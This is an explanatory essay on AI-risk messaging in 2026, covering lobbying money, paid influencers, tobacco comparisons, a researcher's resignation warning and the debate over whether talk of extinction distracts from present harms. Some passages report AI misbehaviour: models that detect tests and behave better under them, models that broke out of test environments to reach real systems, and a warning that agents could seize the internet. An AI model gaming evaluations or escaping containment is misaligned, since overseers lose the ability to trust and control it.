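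Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and AI Impacts names its funders, so the network does fairly well on the test of hidden money. But this information tends not to reach readers. A newspaper may quote the 5% from AI Impacts without saying who paid for the survey. The test of private belief also counts against deliberate exaggeration, because people inventing a danger would be unlikely to describe it as larger in private than in public. The safety leaders polled in February 2026 had a median estimate of 25%, well above the 5% that campaigners usually quote from researchers.

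### Paying for reassurance

The fourth accusation, which involves the most money, is that companies and investors pay for doubt about AI's harms so that governments won't regulate them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the American elections of November 2026, and compares this with lobbying by the oil and drug industries. But the total includes money given to opposing camps, such as Anthropic's gifts to groups that want stricter rules.

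Most of the money went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm and, as Sledge reports, barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's election campaigns.

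The industry's side spent less on candidates than its opponents did. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending up to 6 November at $27.9 million for groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million for those that want more. The second figure combines the Public First network with populist groups whose donors include teachers' unions and technology workers. Another tracker puts the total for all sides at $79 million rather than $72.3 million, but this does not change the comparison much.

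The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

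After that the industry's network grew cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. The competitive race it spent most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where allied groups spent about $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so the results show little about the money's effect, as Gage acknowledges.

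Much of this spending also had nothing to do with raising doubt about AI's harms, because the advertisements made no claims about them. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. Another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Advertisements like these may help to elect politicians who will vote against regulation.

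Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Sledge's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Paid voices and legal pressure

The use of paid influencers fits the accusation more closely. *The Influence Machine* recounts *Wired* magazine's finding that in April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. The brief came from Build American AI, a non-profit funded by Leading the Future, and included sample scripts about China taking American jobs. The agency wanted influencers with left-of-centre audiences, and viewers would not see who had paid for the videos. Build American AI also campaigns openly for data centres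 and has said that it holds $50 million in cash, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026).

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that a marketing company called Urban Legend probably paid over 80 influencers, in at least two dozen AI campaigns, to promote articles that ranged from defences of chip sales to attacks on "AI doomers". Its author, Philip Dowdell, inferred this after following shortened links in social media posts and finding that they passed through an address the company used. Only three of the articles expressed caution about AI. Most of the posts did not mention payment.

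The links are good evidence that somebody organised the campaigns, but weaker evidence of who did. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. For most of the others, Dowdell infers the client from whose interests the article served. OpenAI's president presumably did not order the ones that attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Model Republic is also on one side of this dispute, because it belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct.

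The Midas Project has also faced legal pressure. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for a Californian AI safety law, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. A subpoena isn't a claim about AI's harms, so the three tests don't apply to it, but a small organisation has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond, and others may become more reluctant to speak.

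Opponents of the industry have also had hidden help, perhaps without knowing it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that covertly joined the American debate over data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in making opposition to them look foreign, but it acknowledges in the report that such operations exploit "sincerely held beliefs".

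The fourth accusation has the clearest result on the test of hidden money, because influencers concealed their sponsors from the people they were trying to persuade. There is much less evidence on the other two tests. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation. But they are different people, and someone can fear extinction and still think fifty sets of state rules are a bad way to prevent it.

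### Tobacco and climate change

Campaigners often compare AI companies with cigarette makers, who developed the method of deliberately creating doubt about scientific evidence. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking with lung cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. The committee they created funded respectable scientists, many of whom studied other possible causes of disease. Whenever the evidence against smoking grew stronger, the industry said that more evidence was needed.

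Tobacco companies only had to keep people unsure whether cigarettes were safe, because smokers would put off quitting and governments would put off regulating while scientists seemed to disagree. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about what they knew.

Oil companies and their allies later did much the same with climate change. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in an internal document that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and "cannot be denied". Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway show in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that some of the same scientists helped cast doubt on both dangers.

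These campaigns fail all three tests because the companies publicly contradicted what their own experts had told them, left out qualifications they knew about, and often paid supposedly independent people to speak for them.

The most important difference between the tobacco and AI cases is the state of expert opinion. By the time of the 1969 memo, medical researchers had agreed for years that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry had to invent a disagreement. Experts on AI do disagree about extinction, so a lobbyist who says so is telling the truth, even if he says it only because it helps his client. The heads of several AI companies have also said that their own products might end civilisation, or something like that, whereas tobacco companies never gave such a warning about cigarettes.

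The comparison with tobacco companies still holds in two respects. The first is the demand for certainty before acting. "We don't know that it's dangerous" can be true and still be a poor reason to wait, particularly if waiting would be harmful. The second is how companies treat evidence of present harms, since investigators can establish the facts and companies hold much of the evidence. If a company knew from its own records that its chatbot was harming teenagers but told parents that the science was unsettled, it would be doing what the tobacco companies did.

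Convergence is also easier to recognise afterwards. In 1950, when the first large studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared, a fair-minded doctor could still have had doubts. Someone who compares AI with tobacco may be right about where the science is going, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

### Choosing the harm that persuades

Campaigners for stricter rules also select their message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which harms would persuade Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, three messages for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. On average, a person therefore saw each message about three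 times:

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The messages about children also scored the most consistently, which suggests that their exact wording mattered less.

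Respondents had to choose between messages, so the low score for warnings of extinction means that other messages were more persuasive. It doesn't show that these warnings persuade nobody. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower a theme's score a lot, as a message about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme. The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is too strong, because existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers measured how compelling people found messages on a screen. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter.

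The researchers are open about their purpose. They believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They propose campaigning on everyday harms instead, hoping to win safety tests, independent audits and legal liability that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit this may not work, since public anger over chatbots' effects on children might lead only to an age limit.

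Choosing a persuasive example is ordinary advocacy rather than weaponising. Doctors who want people to stop smoking may talk about wrinkles to teenagers and heart attacks to their parents. The other side also does this. Build American AI's scripts about China used fear for jobs, the theme that had come first in the test. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, Public First's non-profit started a $15 million project in July 2026 to win over conservatives. It presumably uses different words for them than for liberals.

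The choice becomes a problem when it depends on the audience believing something the campaigner knows is wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this when they discuss a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They explain that vivid cases make people think such deaths are more common than they may be, then recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows that advice and leaves out the numbers would fail the second test.

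Suppose two campaigners want compulsory audits of AI models, mainly because they fear extinction. Both tell a parents' meeting about a boy who died. The first says that such cases seem to be rare, that the audits would look for the kind of fault involved in his death, and that she also has a larger worry. The second lets the parents think it happens every week, though he knows the audits he wants would check only whether a model could help build a weapon. He is using the boy's death to win support for audits that would not have saved him. If the parents found out, they would have good reason to feel cheated, even though everything he said about the boy was true.

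### What a motive can show

Logicians consider it a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because the speaker profits from it, and all four accusations make this mistake tempting. A motive is a reason to check a claim, and may be a reason to give the speaker's word no weight, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that some new technology is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn you 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. If she does warn you, the probability rises to:

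(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32, or 32%

Now suppose that the warning comes from a company that would give it 90% of the time in either case, because danger sells:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.05, or 5%

You have learned nothing from the warning, so your estimate stays at 5%. It would fall only if the company were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger than when there was, and hardly anyone accuses AI companies of that.

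A financial motive also doesn't make a claim false. Amodei may profit if people think AI is dangerous, and Andreessen may profit if they think it is safe, so rejecting both claims as false because of profit would be contradictory.

The tobacco companies' obvious motive was a good reason to distrust their promises in 1954. But the case against cigarettes came from doctors who compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and those figures would have been just as damning if the industry had been honest. The memos that came out decades later showed whether the companies had lied, which was a separate question.

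## What happened when an AI researcher resigned with a public warning in September 2026?

In September 2026, employees of an AI company took less than a day to tell the public what they and their colleagues feared from their own product, whereas the tobacco companies' memos took decades to come out. Journalists, politicians, campaigners and the company's chief executive then used the warning in very different ways.

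### What Coxon wrote and what he knew

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers choose sensible words for the press but "express fear privately", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). Coxon also thought the situation might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

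Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from huge amounts of text. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped build its GPT-4o model, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, but had been at Anthropic for only four months. He had therefore heard colleagues at both companies talk about the danger, though his job was not to measure or prevent it. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners".

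He did have first-hand knowledge of one problem. He told Axios that models now detect when researchers are testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that detects a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, so a good result is less reassuring.

Coxon was a good source on what his colleagues believed but a much weaker one on whether they were right, and he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. His account of their beliefs was also broad, since "the people building AI" could mean all of them. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, narrowed this to "some".

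### The reply from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied on 9 September that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

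Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, also supported Coxon. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that employees are generally more concerned the more senior they are. He thought companies carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

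All three still worked for the company, which makes them credible when they say that people there are afraid. Their agreement is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because their opinions are not independent. Colleagues read the same research and discuss it with one another, and a company that presents itself as the safety-minded one will tend to attract worried people.

Hubinger's "correct" also hides a difference in dates. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, whereas Hubinger gave a figure for ten years. Suppose that Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% and that every year were equally dangerous. About 4.3 of the ten years fall before the end of 2030, so the chance of extinction by then would be:

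1 − 0.9⁰·⁴³ ≈ 0.044, or about 4%

Hubinger did not give an estimate for 2030, and his could differ from 4% because he may expect most of the danger to come early or late.

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down by "even an extra year or two", and using the time to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He also warned that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

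Amodei and Coxon still wanted different things. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban and objected to private companies making such decisions at all. paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control, and that Amodei agreed with Coxon as a way to keep control. That is possible, but someone with no hidden motive would also choose slowing down over stopping if they thought a year or two might be enough and expected a careless rival to overtake any company that stopped. In his posts, Coxon had used much the same reasoning to explain why Anthropic's staff stay in the race.

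### How the 10% travelled

Most journalists who used Hubinger's figure quoted it accurately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, kept the qualifiers "personally" and "within the next decade". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, kept both qualifiers in slightly different words.

Others changed the speaker or the period. Stanciuc quoted Hubinger in full, then restated his figure as the odds given by "a serving executive", which makes a researcher's opinion sound more like company policy, although she also called it personal. The writer Cal Newport quoted the word "personally" too, but his headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented an employee's fear as a threat from his employer. paddo quoted the reply correctly but wrote in the summary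 that Hubinger had put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years. paddo probably attached Coxon's date to Hubinger's number by mistake.

Gizmodo quoted Hubinger's agreement but left out his 10% estimate. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also mentioned his concern without the estimate. Readers who saw only the number could miss that it was about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that month.

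Nolan did what few reporters do and gave her readers a survey for comparison. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, she wrote, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. She called the second figure close to Hubinger's. The numbers are close, but they answer different questions. The survey set no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. When AI Impacts added a limit of 100 years in 2023, the median was 5%. Spread evenly over the century, that gives a chance per decade of:

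1 − 0.95⁰·¹ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

Hubinger's estimate is at least twenty times as high. The researchers surveyed may not have thought the risk was spread evenly over time, and those who expected powerful AI only in the middle of the century would have put the risk for the first ten years below 0.5%. Lichtenberg compared Hubinger's estimate with that of Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. A reader of either article could easily conclude that one in ten was an ordinary expert estimate, but it is unusually high for such a short period.

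### The claim, the man and the policy

Coxon's announcement had 115 million views when Axios published its interview on 9 September, over 150 million on 10 September and 169 million on the morning of 13 September. One person can view a post several times, so the Associated Press went too far when it wrote that the posts had reached over 100 million people overnight. Even so, the announcement drew far more views than Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million.

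Nobody has established why the warning spread so widely. Coxon credited the timing, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. paddo thinks the confirmation by Coxon's colleagues was the deciding factor. Lichtenberg points to public anger over data centres and to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against what Coxon wrote.

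Some people did address what he wrote. On 9 September Coxon gave an interview to the television presenter Anderson Cooper. The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus told Cooper and everyone else not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he liked the posts for showing what people at the two companies think. He considered some of Coxon's claims true, others speculative, and some outside Coxon's expertise, and he complained that the media too rarely make these distinctions.

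The coverage of the interview supports his complaint. Marcus thought Coxon was telling Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. TMZ, a celebrity news site, summarized the interview in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) as saying that we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". Two days later, it published *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race*, whose title implies that he gave a date.

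Others attacked Coxon himself. On the conservative website Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote in the headline of *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* that the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated", and the article's keywords included "AI fearmongering" and "Democrat Party". Marcus defended Coxon, though he thought Coxon was wrong about 2030. He said that people apparently on the right were trying to assassinate Coxon's character, that they had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic, and that one "weaponized thread" had presented him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus added that Coxon's politics would have no bearing on whether his colleagues were afraid, which they had confirmed themselves.

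Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg calls the response bipartisan, though politicians agreed more about the danger than about what to do. Cruz's remark didn't commit him to supporting any restriction, and Sanders had started drafting his bill before Coxon resigned. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon had suggested actions for governments and AI researchers, but little for anyone else to do.

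### Was it marketing?

Coxon's finances are the easiest part of the accusation of marketing to check. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested and told Axios he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His remaining interests were not hidden. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if fear made AI companies look more valuable, but a ban on improving models would probably cost him money. He has also become famous and may make a career of independent commentary.

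Coxon's critics found signs of planning. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. This suggests Coxon had briefed people in advance, as many people with an announcement do, but it is not evidence that anyone paid him. Critics also made claims about money from fellowships for safety campaigners. paddo thought these claims were weak but noted that nobody had answered them.

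Coxon does less well on the test of omitted qualifications. He wrote that he had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", without saying that only four months of it were at Anthropic. His claim that "Neither company is acting responsibly" is also hard to reconcile with his statement the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The two are consistent if he regards racing as irresponsible in itself, which he seems to. He gave Axios both facts himself, so he was probably being brief rather than deceptive. The people who called him an entry-level employee left out his more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus suspects that the false dates came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and anyone who relied on it in good faith made a mistake rather than weaponising the dates.

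Coxon's report that executives hide their fear from the press counts against the idea that they invented the danger. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei seemed to agree with Coxon when he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, presumably by playing them down. But Coxon named no executives and published no messages. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic are afraid, but they did not confirm that anyone had hidden it.

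According to paddo, Anthropic officially stated that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That is compatible with Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence, but anyone who read only the statement would have missed that more important fact.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the warning was simply a marketing stunt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and a senior researcher had just told potential investors that the company did not know how to control the product it was trying to build. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the sale still went ahead on 19 November and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day. Nobody can say whether the warnings raised or lowered that price.

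None of this refutes Philip Ball's version of the charge, that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but they aren't evidence of how likely extinction is, because people also make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false.

### From resignation to lawsuit

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio advised others to follow Coxon's example in an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

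Marks shares the fear but stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether Coxon would have done more good by staying. The choice depends on whether a worried employee can change what the company does, which outsiders can hardly judge. It also affects what the public will hear. If the most worried researchers follow Bengio's advice, those who remain will be less worried on average, and a later poll of company staff could show fear declining even though the danger had not changed.

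On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to stop them developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity.

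Those statements may help show what the leaders believed when they decided to carry on, but the non-profits would need other evidence to show that the leaders were right. The lawsuit could also make such statements rarer. If a company's lawyers expect candid remarks to be used in court, the company has a reason to ask its staff to stay silent. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn whether people inside say the same thing in private as in public.

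## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Coxon's warning revived a complaint that critics had been making since 2023, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The complaint combines three claims:

- Members of the public worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction.
- Journalists and politicians give present harms less of their time.
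- Funders and researchers put less money and work into them.

Any of these could be true without the others. Voters might stay just as worried about biased hiring programs while their parliament debates superintelligence. Researchers have tested the claim about the public in experiments, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

### The complaint in 2023 and 2026

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, the editors gave two reasons for this view. They thought the idea of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought it lets a narrow group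 of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Neither reason is quite the same as saying that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

Some people in power agreed with *Nature*. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate problems. Meta was developing advanced models, so the argument that extinction talk is a distraction can serve an AI company's interests as well as those of its critics.

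By 2026 this complaint was common on the left. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (24 September 2026), Branko Marcetic called the debate about extinction largely beside the point. His main example was an American military analyst who used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to support a boarding party before officials noticed the mistake. He accepted that superintelligence was worth worrying about, but said people were so fixated on it that they forgot harms like this.

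The example only partly fits his complaint. CNN reported the incident ten days after Coxon's posts, so at least some journalists were still investigating present harms. Marcetic also points out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten humanity, so the faulty report is an existential worry too.

Researchers who study present harms blame the companies more directly. In May the linguist Emily Bender accused them of telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Timnit Gebru made a similar charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), adding that executives lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. O'Donovan and colleagues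 used their 3% finding to urge policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

### What headlines do to people's worries

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

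Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate harms to society, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

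Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. "Clear" marks changes that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

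| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (clear) | not asked | +0.25 (clear) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (clear) | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce several positive results even if no headline had any effect:

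69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in February, more capable of causing immediate harm too, which is the opposite of distraction. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so the experiments are better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

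At the outset, in June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The experiments have two limits as a test of public concern. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas real readers may see such stories for years. The rating scale also didn't make participants choose between the dangers, and someone who rates both nine out of ten may have time to write to a politician about only one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, and gave some the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

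Some readers have taken the result too far. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, rightly treats the experiments as evidence only against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

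### News and politics

Extinction takes up a fairly small part of the news about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third (32.9%) covered legal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental harm in 1.9%. Environmental harm, one of the subjects Bender says the companies want people to ignore, received about a quarter as much coverage as existential risks.

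These figures are approximate. A language model sorted the articles, and the researchers found in a sample that it had put about 15% of the harms into a plainly wrong category. They also had to leave out most paywalled articles.

Even exact shares of coverage would not show whether one subject displaced another. Suppose a newspaper publishes 95 articles on AI's present harms and five on extinction one year, then 180 and 20 the next. The share about present harms falls from 95% to 90%, but their number nearly doubles. Without the extra articles on extinction, the newspaper might have printed more about bias, or more about subjects unrelated to AI. A researcher would have to estimate which, and no study seems to have done so.

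A second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that American outlets' coverage differed somewhat with their political outlook. When covering the safety and failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to misuse. Right-leaning outlets also gave less space to economic and environmental harm (25.7% of their articles, against 36.7% for left-leaning outlets). Talk of extinction would produce this pattern if it drew attention away from present harms, but conservative editors may also be less interested in inequality and the environment whatever the technology.

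The political evidence consists only of individual cases. The strongest support for the distraction claim comes from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. California's SB 1047 is another case. Bareis and colleagues report critics' view that bills like it steer American debate towards speculative threats, and quote the bill's concern with models "not yet known to exist".

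But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. In the same months, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Legislators did not forget present harms, but they might have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody appears to have published a count of hearings, bills and laws before and after 2023, which would help test this, especially if compared with counts from countries where the warnings received less notice.

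### Money and research

A few figures on funding for work on AI's present harms show no sign of a collapse. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the research institute that Gebru founded rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, without saying by when.

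The increases are weak evidence against the distraction claim. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August grants before that spring's warnings could influence them. ChatGPT had also made donors more interested in all kinds of AI, and present harms might have received a larger share of the new money if extinction had been less prominent.

The claim also assumes that the two causes draw on the same money. Dustin Moskovitz's donations to research on existential risk took nothing from campaigns against biased AI if he would otherwise have spent the money on malaria. A better test would be to look for donors who moved their grants from one cause to the other, or for researchers who changed subject and gave funding as the reason. Nobody has published such a test either.

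### The opposite complaint

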